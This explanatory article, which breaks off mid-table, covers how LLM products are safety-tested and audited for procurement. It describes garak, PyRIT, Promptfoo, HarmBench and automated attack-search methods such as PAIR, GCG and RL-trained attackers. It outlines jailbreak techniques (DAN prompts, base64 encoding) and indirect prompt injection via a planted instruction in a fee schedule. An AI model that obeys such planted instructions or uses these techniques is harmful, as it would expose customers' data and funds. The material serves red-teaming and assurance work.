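# Third-party safety tools and audits for language models, and their use as evidence in procurement

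## Background: who tests a language-model product, and for whom

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply by predicting one small piece of text after another. Few companies train such models, but many more sell products built on them, such as assistants that answer customers, summarise contracts or search a firm's files. These products can give false or abusive answers, disclose private data, or take actions that nobody authorised, so outside firms now sell ways to check them. Some sell software that attacks a product to find its weak points. Others sell classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "abusive" and "harmless", to screen what users and the product write. Auditors examine a product and report a conclusion. AI assurance is the work of giving other people grounds to trust a system. The UK government's *Trusted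 third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market and estimates that this market contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024.

Organisations use much of this evidence in procurement, the process of choosing a supplier. A vendor attaches test results, audit reports and certificates to its bid, and the buyer has to decide how much to rely on them. That depends on who examined the product, which version they examined, and what they were looking for.

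### A bid to supply a bank

In a hypothetical example, a software company (the vendor) is bidding to supply a retail bank (the buyer) with an assistant that will chat with customers on the bank's website. The vendor rents its model from the company that trained it (the developer) and reaches it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The assistant will answer questions about accounts and fees, block lost cards and refund certain charges.

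Researchers already use test beds much like this. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes a benchmark of 97 banking tasks in which a second model plays the customer. The assistant has to find the bank's rules by searching about 700 policy documents, then use tools that read and change a database. It passes a task only if the database ends up in the correct state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists the ordinary failures of customer-service assistants: giving wrong information, breaking a policy, leaving a transaction unfinished and misreading what the customer wants. Customers who try to make the assistant misbehave cause further failures.

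The vendor's product has several layers, and no single party controls them all.

| Layer | What it does in the bank's assistant | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes the replies and chooses when to use a tool | Developer |
| System instructions | Set the assistant's tone, duties and forbidden topics in every conversation | Vendor, on the bank's advice |
| Retrieved documents | Supply fee schedules and policies relevant to the question | Bank writes them; vendor builds the search |
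| Connected tools | Look up an account, block a card, refund a charge | Vendor connects them; bank grants access |
| Input and output filters | Screen customers' messages and the assistant's replies | Vendor, and sometimes the company hosting the model |

Together these layers make up the target system, which a safety assessment ought to examine. Microsoft, which sells access to models through its cloud service, divides an AI application into fewer layers (platform, application and usage) and generally assigns responsibility for security to whoever performs the task. The boundaries can be hard to see from outside. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's Azure service switches on content filtering that OpenAI's own API does not apply to the same underlying model. Two vendors can therefore sell the bank "the same model" in products that behave differently.

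Risk also depends on how the bank deploys the product. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that assessments should examine the deployment, with its particular tools, access rights and controls, because an assistant that can only read test data carries a different risk from the same assistant with access to live accounts. On this view, a vendor's assessment can contribute evidence but is not sufficient for a bank that will configure the product in its own way.

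### Why the bank cannot check the assistant alone

The bank could ask its staff to try the assistant for a week. They would learn something, but the assistant may give different answers to the same question. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so one would expect identical replies.

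In practice the replies still differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The replies differed because the servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, and rounding then makes the sums differ very slightly, which occasionally changes which token scores highest. When the company's researchers rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 replies matched, but the servers ran more slowly. Repeatable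 output is therefore possible, but whoever runs the servers decides whether to provide it, and in the invented case the bank does not run them.

It is a safety problem if a model refuses a harmful request on one run and complies on another. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how common such reversals are. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each at varying temperatures, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received different labels on different runs. This figure overstates how often a model switches between safe and dangerous replies, because some of the variation came from the labelling itself and requests for copyrighted text varied far more than the rest. The results still show that one attempt per request is a poor basis for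 judging a model's safety.

Stronger models have a version of the same problem. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, including requests to the internal IT desk of an online bank. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of the tasks on all 20. If every task had been equally likely to succeed, almost none would have succeeded 20 times in a row, so the failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. A tester who happens to pick the easy ones will see a nearly faultless product. Even with a representative set of tasks, a tester can easily miss rare faults. A fault that appears in 1% of conversations has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 independent trials.

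Financial agents, AI systems that act through tools, can also reach the same decision through different actions, and bank staff reading the chat window would not see the difference. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, replayed such agents' work and found that their decisions agreed 94–95% of the time. The sequences of tool use behind those decisions, including each tool's inputs and outputs, agreed only 45–52% of the time.

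What the staff learn also goes out of date. A developer can retrain a model, revise a filter or send requests to a different version without changing the name the vendor uses to request the model. Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documentation of nine developers that sell access to their models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used the name deepseek-chat for ten documented releases over nineteen months. All nine developers also offered dated or otherwise versioned names, which a vendor can use to request a fixed version, but none published a way for outsiders to confirm that the model currently in use is the one described in its safety evaluation. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that even behind one dated OpenAI name, the serving configuration kept changing, although the company considered the model unchanged.

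The effect on behaviour can be large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two sets of tests run on ChatGPT-5 through the API, one from August 2025 and the other from October. The first set showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and the second showed about the reverse. Different teams ran the two sets, which might explain some of the gap. But their results for an older model, ChatGPT-4o, were similar, so a change in ChatGPT-5 is the more likely cause.

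A technically able buyer could watch for such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method that compares the token probabilities some APIs return and can detect a change as small as one step of further training. But few outsiders monitor these services, and the bank could not tell from a detected change alone whether the assistant had become less safe.

The vendor knows things that a demonstration won't show, such as the exact system instructions, the failures its engineers met during development and the complaints of earlier clients. The NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications, counts this access to relevant material as an advantage of self-assessment in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), though it regards both internal and independent evaluation as important. The difficulty for the bank is that the vendor has the best information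 but also wants the contract.

The vendor in turn knows less than the developer. In *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, identifies a risk that firms deploying "closed-access" models, which stay under the developer's control, lack meaningful influence over how those models process personal data. Contracts can further limit what the vendor can learn. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms that either restrict benchmarking outright or forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking.

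An American bank cannot simply rely on its supervisors' guidance, either. Hsu and colleagues note that the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI and agents.

### First, second and third parties

The usual terms for types of assessor come from manufacturing and trade. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, classifies assessors by their relation to what they assess.

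A first-party assessment comes from the organisation that provides the product. This includes the vendor's tests of its own assistant and those of a consultant acting on the vendor's behalf and under its control. A second-party assessment comes from somebody with an interest in using the product. This includes the bank's own trials and those of a testing firm working under the bank's direction. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. To judge whether an outside firm's report is independent, the reader therefore needs to know who controlled the work. Independence is also a matter of degree, since the vendor often pays the assessor.

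These roles depend on what is being tested and for whom. The bank is a second party when it examines the vendor's assistant. Once it offers that assistant to its own customers, it becomes a service provider, and its assurances to them and to its supervisors are first-party claims. Hsu and colleagues build their scheme around the bank's role as provider. At the lowest level, the bank compiles evidence for a claim about its own deployment. At the next, it tests the deployment in its own environment. At the highest, a qualified independent assessor runs those same tests.

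*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, gives the usual reasons for preferring outside reviewers to purely internal review: fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise and approaches. Independence does not fix a badly designed test, however, and the paper acknowledges that evaluations often fail to measure what the assessor intends.

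### Tests, filters, audits and certificates

Bids often fail to distinguish between several kinds of evidence that serve different purposes. Suppose the bank is mainly worried that someone will persuade the assistant to reveal another customer's balance. A team of testers writes and sends 500 messages designed to extract a balance, and records that six succeed. This is a test, specifically the kind called red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The result describes those 500 attempts on that version of the assistant, and is not enough by itself to decide whether six leaks are tolerable.

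A filter is part of the product and keeps running in every conversation after testing ends. It might scan each reply for account details and withhold any reply that contains them, but the filter also needs testing. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, separates tests of an application's outputs from tests of components such as input filters. A bank would want both, because a filter could catch every balance in a laboratory trial and still miss one that the assistant sends by email through a connected tool.

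An audit starts from criteria set in advance. The criteria might require, for example, that the assistant never disclose one customer's data to another and that the vendor repeat its tests after every change of model. The auditor gathers evidence, which may include the testers' results and the vendor's records, and reports how far the product meets the criteria. ISO/IEC's definition allows a company to audit itself, but a buyer needs an audit in the narrower sense of an independent assessment against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion.

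A certificate records that somebody has decided the criteria were met. ISO/IEC uses the word "certification" only when a third party makes this statement, and calls the provider's own statement a "declaration". The statement covers a defined scope, the issuing body can suspend or withdraw it, and it carries no legal guarantee of its own. If the vendor advertises "independently tested and certified AI" in its brochure, the test may cover the developer's model and the certificate may cover the vendor's management procedures. Neither would then show whether the finished assistant leaks account balances.

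### Counting a filter's mistakes

Many filters score each message, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. The vendor sets a threshold, and the filter blocks every message that scores above it. A "positive" is any message the filter flagged, whether or not it is harmful. Suppose the bank's customers send 10,000 messages, 100 of them abusive, and the vendor has set the threshold at 0.8. The counts below are invented.

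| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive message (100) | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| Harmless message (9,900) | 198 false positives | 9,702 true negatives |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful messages that the filter catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Harmless messages still make up about 71% of the messages the filter blocks (198 of 278), because they are much more common than harmful ones.

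Lowering the threshold to 0.5 might raise the number of abusive messages caught to 95 and the number of messages wrongly blocked to 990. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The bank can judge that better than the vendor, since one of the 990 messages might be from an angry customer trying to report a stolen card.

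## Categories of outside safety tools

A vendor bidding for a bank's contract might use the term "safety tools" for a product that attacks its assistant, another that screens customers' messages and another that files the results. These tools support very different claims, and a buyer can distinguish them by asking what goes into each one, what comes out and when it runs. A scanner takes a set of attacks and records how one version of the assistant responded, usually before launch. A filter takes a live message and scores or blocks it.

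Three open-source tools, garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo, carry out automated red teaming, in which software writes, sends and scores the attacks. Their functions overlap a good deal, but each was designed around a different view of what testers need.

### Probe libraries: garak

A probe library is a collection of ready-made attacks, each paired with an automatic check on the model's replies. One example is garak, free software maintained by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare it to Nmap, which sends data to the machines on a network and analyses the responses.

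In garak, a generator is the connection to the target system, which can be a bare model or a whole application with its filters and tools. A probe sends prompts that test for one kind of weakness. Some probes use "do anything now" (DAN) prompts, which tell a model to play a character who has no rules. Another tests whether the model, when asked for help with code, recommends software packages that do not exist, because a criminal could register an invented name and fill the package with malware. Detectors check whether the replies show the weakness being tested. Buffs alter the prompts before garak sends them, for instance by paraphrasing them or encoding them in base64, which makes text look like a random string of characters.

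To scan the bank's assistant, the vendor would write a short file describing how to reach it over the web, then run one command. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the program runs every active probe unless the user selects particular ones, and collects five replies to each prompt by default. It then prints a line for each pairing of probe and detector, with a figure such as 840/840, meaning that 840 of 840 replies were acceptable. It also saves a web page of scores, a list of the successful attacks and a full log. An auditor can reconstruct the test from the log, which holds the model's settings, every prompt, every reply and the scores, according to garak's *FAQ*.

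Users often run much less than garak's full probe library. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used 35 probe variants, 17 of them DAN prompts, in seven groups and tried each variant three times per model. The bank therefore learns little from the mention of "a garak scan" in a bid unless it knows which probes the vendor ran.

The scores also depend on the detectors, which vary in quality. The DAN detector searches for phrases such as "Developer Mode" and can miss a model that complies without using them. The detector for invented packages is much more reliable because it looks up each name in a public software repository. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the project measures detectors against labelled examples, but the project has not measured all of them. garak's *Reporting* states that when a detector's error rates are unknown, the margin of error is calculated as if the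 detector were perfect. The margin printed beside those results therefore covers only random variation in the replies.

According to garak's FAQ, its results do not have scientific validity, and scores from different probes should not be compared. To give users a reference point, garak also grades each result from 1 (worst) to 5 by comparing it with the results of a set of recent models. When it combines grades, it keeps the lowest so that good results cannot hide a serious failure.

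A good score can reflect a lack of ability. In NVIDIA's example, ChatGPT was far more vulnerable to encoded attacks than text-babbage-001, an older and weaker model. The older model probably could not decode most of the messages, so it could not obey them.

Derczynski and colleagues reject the use of garak as a benchmark because they think a failure exists only relative to a policy for the model's use. The bank would therefore first have to decide what its assistant must never do. They also note that garak does not address weaknesses in the wider system, such as poor access controls. Garak has since grown to more than 190 probes in release 0.18.0, including some for agents and some that adapt to the target's replies. But a garak result is still mainly evidence of whether particular known attacks worked on a particular configuration.

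### Frameworks for composing attacks: PyRIT

PyRIT, from Microsoft's internal red team, is for testers who want to build their own attacks by combining components. Datasets supply prompts and attack templates. Converters transform a prompt, for example by rephrasing it a hundred ways or turning it into a Word document, and testers can stack several of them. Attacks control the order of events, over one message or a long conversation. Scorers assess the outcome, and a memory stores the exchanges so that the next message can build on earlier ones.

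In PyRIT, the target is whatever receives the prompt. It can be a chatbot or a storage account whose contents a model will read later. Using a storage account lets a tester try indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model consults. In the bank's case, the tester could plant a false instruction in a fee schedule, ask the assistant an ordinary question about fees, and score the answer.

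For a more routine run, the tester picks a scenario, which Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes as a reusable package of attack strategies, datasets and scoring. The tester then names the system to attack and starts the scan from the command line. One built-in scenario comes from garak and tests encoded prompts. Testers who prefer to work by hand can use a graphical interface.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) credits PyRIT with moving Microsoft's red team from fully manual probing to work supported by automation. In a Microsoft blog post, *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship*, vsriramdas (2026) counts more than 70 converters and 53 datasets in PyRIT but describes them as building blocks that a team has to assemble into its own testing process. Microsoft also sells a more finished version, the hosted AI Red Teaming Agent, which runs on PyRIT and which Microsoft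 (2025) offered in public preview.

Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT tests how a model responds to manipulation but does not itself represent an agent's permissions or the execution of its tools. This matters for an assistant with access to accounts. Suppose a tester claims to be a branch manager and the assistant replies that it has refunded £500. PyRIT can score the reply, but the refund system may have rejected the request. The assistant could also refuse after the money has moved. The tester would have to check the account database as well to see whether a refund was made. The Alliance also notes that PyRIT keeps detailed logs but doesn't produce a formal report, so any formal "PyRIT report" in a bid was produced by the vendor or another product.

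PyRIT is changing quickly. Version 1.0.0 came out on 24 July 2026, a month after the Alliance's evaluation. Rubinlake's *PyRIT Assess* warns that this version renamed core concepts and changed how PyRIT stores results, so scripts and records from earlier versions need conversion. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page lists 1.2.1 as the current release. A vendor comparing this year's results with last year's should state both versions.

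### Test generators: Promptfoo

Promptfoo generates new attacks tailored to a specific application. The user fills in a configuration file with the system's address, the kinds of weakness to look for, and a description of what the application is for, which Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* calls the "purpose". Plugins use this description to generate malicious requests, and strategies then change how Promptfoo delivers them, for example by encoding them or spreading them over several messages. The catalogue includes finance plugins, which test whether a model invents market data or agrees with risky investment plans.

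Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a run in three phases. First, the program on the user's machine requests attacks from Promptfoo's cloud service, where AI models write them. The program then sends the attacks to the application and evaluates the replies, generating follow-up attacks until one works or it reaches a limit on attempts. Finally, it produces a summary listing each weakness, its severity and possible remedies. Since the attacks come from an outside service, the bank may want to know what information about its systems the vendor has to send there.

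*An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by the security consultancy NVISO, describes a test of a chatbot that NVISO built to report the weather, fetch company documents and send email. Ordinary users were allowed to request only the weather, but no code enforced this rule. The software gave the model each user's role and relied on the model to refuse forbidden requests. Promptfoo generated such requests, and another model graded the replies. At first 93.33% of the tests passed, but the figure fell to 86.66% after a human reviewer found a breach that the grader had missed.

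Correcting one verdict changed the pass rate by a fifteenth, so there were evidently 15 tests, of which 13 passed. When NVISO added a strategy that revises an attack after each failure, the pass rate dropped to 73.3%, or 11 of 15. With so few tests, chance could explain the difference. The missed breach is more instructive, because a buyer reading only the automatic summary would have seen one failure instead of two.

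A generated test suite fits the application better than a general library does, but how well it fits depends on the description it was generated from. If the vendor describes the assistant as answering questions about fees and forgets to mention that it can issue refunds, the generator is unlikely to produce attacks that target refunds. The bank should ask for the configuration file along with the score so that it can check the description.

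Promptfoo remains open source. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would acquire the company, and promised to continue the public project. OpenAI's *Red teaming* now recommends Promptfoo for open-source work, and OpenAI offers large customers a separate managed service.

### Public benchmarks and human testers

A benchmark suite gives every model the same test. HarmBench, released in 2024, combines a fixed list of harmful requests with a standard classifier that judges whether each reply fulfils the request. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), from the red-teaming vendor Dreadnode, distinguishes such suites, which measure models, from the practical work of attacking a system. The bank could use a benchmark to compare the models behind two bids, provided both vendors used the same version and judge.

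The judge is easy to overlook because testers can use a benchmark's questions without its scoring method. A code example in Microsoft's *PyRIT Scan* loads HarmBench's requests and counts an attack as successful whenever the scorer finds no refusal. Under that rule, a confused or useless answer counts as a safety failure. The result may be useful to the vendor, but it isn't comparable with a published HarmBench score.

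Fixed tests also become less useful over time, because developers train against them and the questions can leak into training data. Derczynski and colleagues call this "dataset rot", where scores keep rising while less and less of the dataset represents the problems that real users meet. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* that this can create a false sense of security. A general list of harmful requests will also miss risks specific to one deployment, such as a question about another customer's balance.

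A human red-team service supplies skilled testers for a limited time. The client gives them access, goals and rules about what they may touch, and receives a written report on the weaknesses they find, preferably with enough detail to repeat each attack. Padmakumar and colleagues regard human and automated testing as complementary, because people bring creativity and a sense of what real users would try, while software can cover far more prompts. At the bank, human testers could notice that an ordinary refund rule becomes dangerous when a customer splits one claim into ten. If they find nothing, the bank needs to know how long they looked and what access they had.

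### Tools that run in live conversations

A hosted moderation service is a classifier that its provider runs. The vendor's application sends it text and gets back labels or scores for categories such as threats and hate, and the vendor chooses how the application uses them. A guard model does a similar job but is a language model, trained to label prompts or replies as allowed or not under a written policy. Many guard models are available to download, so the vendor can keep a fixed version on its own servers, whereas the provider of a hosted service decides when to change the model.

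Published accuracy figures for these products can rarely be compared directly. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of the documentation for a Mozilla.ai library of guard models, records how each score was obtained, including the dataset revision. The software treats two scores as comparable only if these records match.

A runtime gateway relays requests and replies between the application and the model. It may call a moderation service or guard model to check a message, but it also acts on the verdict by blocking the message, removing an account number or recording the event. It cannot control traffic that bypasses it.

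A gateway can miss violations or block safe prompts, and how a vendor summarises these two kinds of error can change which setting looks best. cdot65's *Metrics & Evaluation*, the manual for a tool that tunes such filters, uses "coverage", which is the lower of the share of violations caught and the share of safe prompts let through. For the bank's invented filter, coverage is 80% at a threshold of 0.8, where this is the share of abusive messages caught, and 90% at 0.5, where this is the share of harmless messages let through. The lower threshold therefore scores better, although it blocks five times as many harmless messages.

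Monitoring tools score conversations and show the trend to the people running the service, who may learn of a problem only after it has reached customers. The measures can be crude. For example, DataRobot's monitoring product includes a check of whether a reply stays on topic and a score called ROUGE-1, which counts the words a reply shares with the documents the system retrieved. A reply that says "This fee is refundable" can therefore score well even if the document says "This fee is not refundable". Unlike tests before launch, monitoring shows what real customers ask, and the vendor may be able to share such records from an earlier client.

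Compliance platforms are further removed from the assistant's behaviour. They produce an organised file by storing policies, test reports and approvals and linking each document to a requirement in a law or standard. They also remind staff when something is missing or out of date.

### Cases that cross the boundaries

One guard model can serve both as a filter that protects customers and as the judge that decides which attacks count as successful in the test statistics. If the vendor uses it for both, a harmful reply that slips past the filter will probably slip past the judge too, and the vendor will count the attack as a failure. Some blind spots are predictable from the training data. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that the datasets behind most content-safety models contain few examples of malware or data theft, so they used garak's detectors to score such attacks in their own experiments.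 A guard model may also miss a reply that discloses a stranger's account balance, because the reply is polite and contains no banned words. The vendor should judge that attack by comparing the reply with the account records.

A vendor that runs garak on its own assistant has made a first-party assessment, even though it did not write the scanner. The vendor chose the probes, the configuration and the run to include in its bid, and it could have discarded worse runs. The full log helps the bank check the work, but it is an ordinary text file that the vendor could edit. The bank could instead run the same probes on a test copy of the assistant, or ask for a scan by an independent firm. Neither the tool's reputation nor its inclusion in a public list resolves these problems. The OECD includes garak in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* but states that it has not vetted or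 endorsed the tools listed there.

A compliance platform can hold that same log, with a date and the name of the person who approved it. This is useful evidence that the vendor keeps records and follows a procedure. But a completed entry for "adversarial testing" may mean only that somebody uploaded a file, and the platform would accept a scan even if it showed 40 failures. Some products now combine testing with record-keeping, so the buyer should ask about the test and the record separately.

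| Category | What goes in, what comes out | When it runs | What the bank could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe library (garak) | Ready-made attacks; pass counts and a log | Before launch and after changes | Do these known attacks work on this version? |
| Attack framework (PyRIT) | The tester's goals and chosen components; scored conversations | Before launch and after changes | Can a skilled tester reach a specific harmful goal, such as a planted instruction in a fee schedule? |
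| Test generator (Promptfoo) | A description of the application; new attacks and graded replies | During development and before launch | Does the assistant resist attacks written for its stated duties? |
| Benchmark suite (HarmBench) | A fixed list of requests; a standard score | When choosing a model | How do two models compare on the same general test? |
| Human red-team service | Access, goals and time; written findings | Before launch and at intervals | What did skilled people find that the automated tests missed? |
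| Moderation service or guard model | A message or reply; a label or score | In each conversation | What kinds of text can the product recognise, and with what error rates on the bank's own messages? |
| Runtime gateway | Traffic to and from the model; blocked or altered messages and a log | In each conversation | Which rules does the product enforce, and on which routes? |
| Monitoring tool | Records of live use; trends and alerts | After launch | What is going wrong with real customers, and how soon does the vendor notice? |
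| Compliance platform | Documents and approvals; an organised file | Throughout the contract | Did the vendor keep the records it promised, and who approved them? |

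## How automated red teaming searches for failures

Garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo each run a version of the same procedure, though they look different to their users. They send an attack, score the reply, then send another attack. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the next attack. That choice affects how many failures testers find and, more importantly for a buyer, what kinds of failures they find.

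### The search loop

Automated red teaming needs a goal set, which lists the outcomes the tester is trying to provoke, such as "the assistant reveals another customer's balance". An attacker, which may be a stored list, a program or a language model, supplies the attempts. The target is the system under test, and a judge scores how far each reply achieves the goal. A budget limits the number of attempts.

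```
given: GOALS, ATTACKER, TARGET, JUDGE, BUDGET
history = empty

repeat until BUDGET is spent:
    goal    = choose one of GOALS, in light of history
    attempt = ATTACKER writes an attempt at goal, in light of history
    reply   = TARGET responds, in words or actions
    score   = JUDGE rates reply against goal
    add goal, attempt, reply and score to history

return history
```

Suppose the vendor bidding for the bank's contract has 20 goals and a limit of 1,000 attempts. A program that ignores earlier results would make 50 attempts at each goal. If it used those results instead, it might follow an attempt that nearly got the assistant to pay an improper refund with 30 variations of the same request. That would leave fewer attempts for the other goals, so any method that uses earlier results has to divide its attempts between pursuing known weaknesses and looking for new ones.

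*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that first tests every category of risk, then uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance testing categories with known failures against exploring those with few tests. In general, a program using this method keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each category, draws one value at random from each range, and tests the category with the highest draw. The program often picks categories with many known failures, but it still sometimes picks one with few tests because that category's range is wide. CART also stores each prompt with the reply, the judge's reasons and any existing test case the prompt was developed from, so a reviewer can trace how the program reached a finding.

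CART found more failures than replaying its starting cases did, on every target where the researchers could compare the two. But Zhang and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often a system fails in real use, because the program deliberately concentrates on weak spots. If 100 of the vendor's 1,000 attempts succeed, the bank cannot conclude that one in ten conversations will go wrong.

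The search also depends on the judge, since a false alarm misdirects later attempts. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), people confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that software had flagged.

### The main families of attacker

The attacks a tester can try depend on their access to the target model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and can observe its internal calculations. At the middle level, the tester sends messages and receives the model's text along with token probabilities. At the lowest level, the tester receives only the text. The bank's vendor has one of the two lower levels, depending on whether the developer's API returns token probabilities.

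Fixed probes need little access and almost no computing. The attacks come from a stored list, so the tester knows the number of queries in advance. For example, 200 probes run five times each make 1,000 queries. If the tester cannot run the whole list, the order matters. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) examines how to pick the next attack from a fixed library when attempts are limited, and counts the resources used to choose each attack as well as those used to run it.

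An attacker model that revises its attempts also works with text alone. It reads the target's last reply and the judge's score, then writes a new version, as in PAIR, a method from 2023. TAP, a related method, explores several lines of revision at once and drops the unpromising ones. The tester must pay for the attacker and the judge as well as the target, but can rent all three. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) revises the strategy itself. A coding agent rewrites the program that produces the attempts, so it can add or reorder steps as well as reword a message. The method needs no retraining and no specialised chips.

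Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights so that successful outputs become more likely. Perez and colleagues used it for red teaming in 2022, alongside a simpler method in which one language model wrote many test questions and the researchers kept those that made another model misbehave. Several recent projects use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Suppose the attacker writes 16 attempts at one goal and four succeed. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25. The algorithm subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. It then makes the successes more likely and the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every adjusted score is zero and the attacker learns nothing about that goal.

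Training an automated attacker takes many queries. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) used 36,864 attempts per training run, and each run used a single data-centre chip. A vendor would probably train its attacker against an open model that it can run itself, then use the finished attacker on its own product.

Evolutionary search keeps a collection of attempts, alters some of them, and keeps the altered versions that score well. Some versions of the method also reward variety. Rainbow Teaming (2024) sorts attempts into a grid, for instance by type of harm and style of attack, and keeps the best one in each cell, so a mediocre attempt is kept if it is the only one in its cell. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) describes a successor, Ruby Teaming, which adds a cache.

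Gradient-based search requires the model's weights. The best-known example, GCG, dates from 2023. It estimates how replacing each token in a short string would change the probability of the reply the attacker wants, tests a batch of promising replacements, and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues say GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. They consider current gradient methods unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly with text.

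The bank's vendor could not run GCG on a rented model. It could run GCG on an open model and try the resulting strings on its own assistant, but *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) notes that such attacks transfer poorly between models.

| Family | Access to the target | Computing | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probes | Messages and replies | Very little | Number of probes times number of repetitions |
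| Attacker model that revises | Messages and replies | Rented attacker and judge models | Several per goal, up to a limit |
| Evolutionary search | Messages and replies | Rented models, over many rounds | Often hundreds or thousands |
| Reinforcement learning | Messages and replies, from the target or a stand-in | Chips to retrain the attacker | Tens of thousands or more in training, few afterwards |
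| Gradient-based search | The model's weights | Chips to run the target and calculate gradients | About 256,000 for one GCG string |

### Experiments on widening the search

Many methods start from a list of existing harmful requests, called seeds, and tend to produce requests similar to them. Diao and colleagues built AutoRed to work without seeds. Its attacker model receives a description of an invented person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and writes a harmful request from that person's point of view. The researchers tried a first batch of requests on six small open models, then trained a verifier model to predict how many of the six would give an unsafe reply. The verifier could score new requests from 0 to 6 without querying any target model, and low-scoring requests went back to the attacker for revision.

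The researchers then tried the requests on eight larger models from 2024. Requests with the top score got an unsafe reply from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time. Each of four collections of human-written requests succeeded less than 8% of the time on every model. This comparison favours AutoRed because it had already filtered its requests for success against six models. The human-written collections were also public, so developers may have trained against them.

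The evidence for greater variety is more direct. On a measure of how much the requests in a set differ from one another, AutoRed's hardest set scored 0.83 and GCG's set scored 0.47. But revision was inefficient, and when the researchers sent back 50,000 requests that had scored zero, the first round produced 618 that scored 5 or 6.

AutoRed searches for harmful requests of any kind, but a vendor often has a particular failure in mind, perhaps one that no existing classifier recognises. Padmakumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as an attacker to find such specific failures. The tester describes a goal in ordinary language. A much larger model then writes specific examples of the goal, suggests ways to disguise the request, and drafts a marking scheme. During training, the attacker used these materials to write attempts, and a judge applied the marking scheme to the target's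 replies. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt, 0 for a failed one, and −0.2 for an output too badly formatted to use.

Training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on goals it had met in training, but only from 21% to 29% on new goals. The 85% and 29% are not strictly comparable, because a language model judged the familiar goals and garak's detectors judged the new ones. For some new goals the success rate was zero because the larger model's examples had drifted away from what the detector checks for, so a tester who read only the final score could wrongly conclude that the target was safe.

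*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary method that made breadth part of the search objective. The method looked for six categories of failure, including tool misuse and disclosure of private data. It had to meet requirements for coverage, the share of categories with at least one finding, and for diversity, the degree to which attempts differed from one another. The researchers also scored novelty, measured as distance from the starting prompts and from publicly known attacks.

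With equal query budgets against the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the method found 47 failures that experts confirmed. AdvPrompter, another automated method, found 23, standard attack templates found 18, and three human experts found 12. The researchers then removed or relaxed one requirement at a time.

| Version of the method | Failures found | Categories covered, of six | New attack patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
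| Full method, up to 1,000 prompts | 47 | 6 | 12 |
| No diversity requirement | 39 | 4 | 6 |
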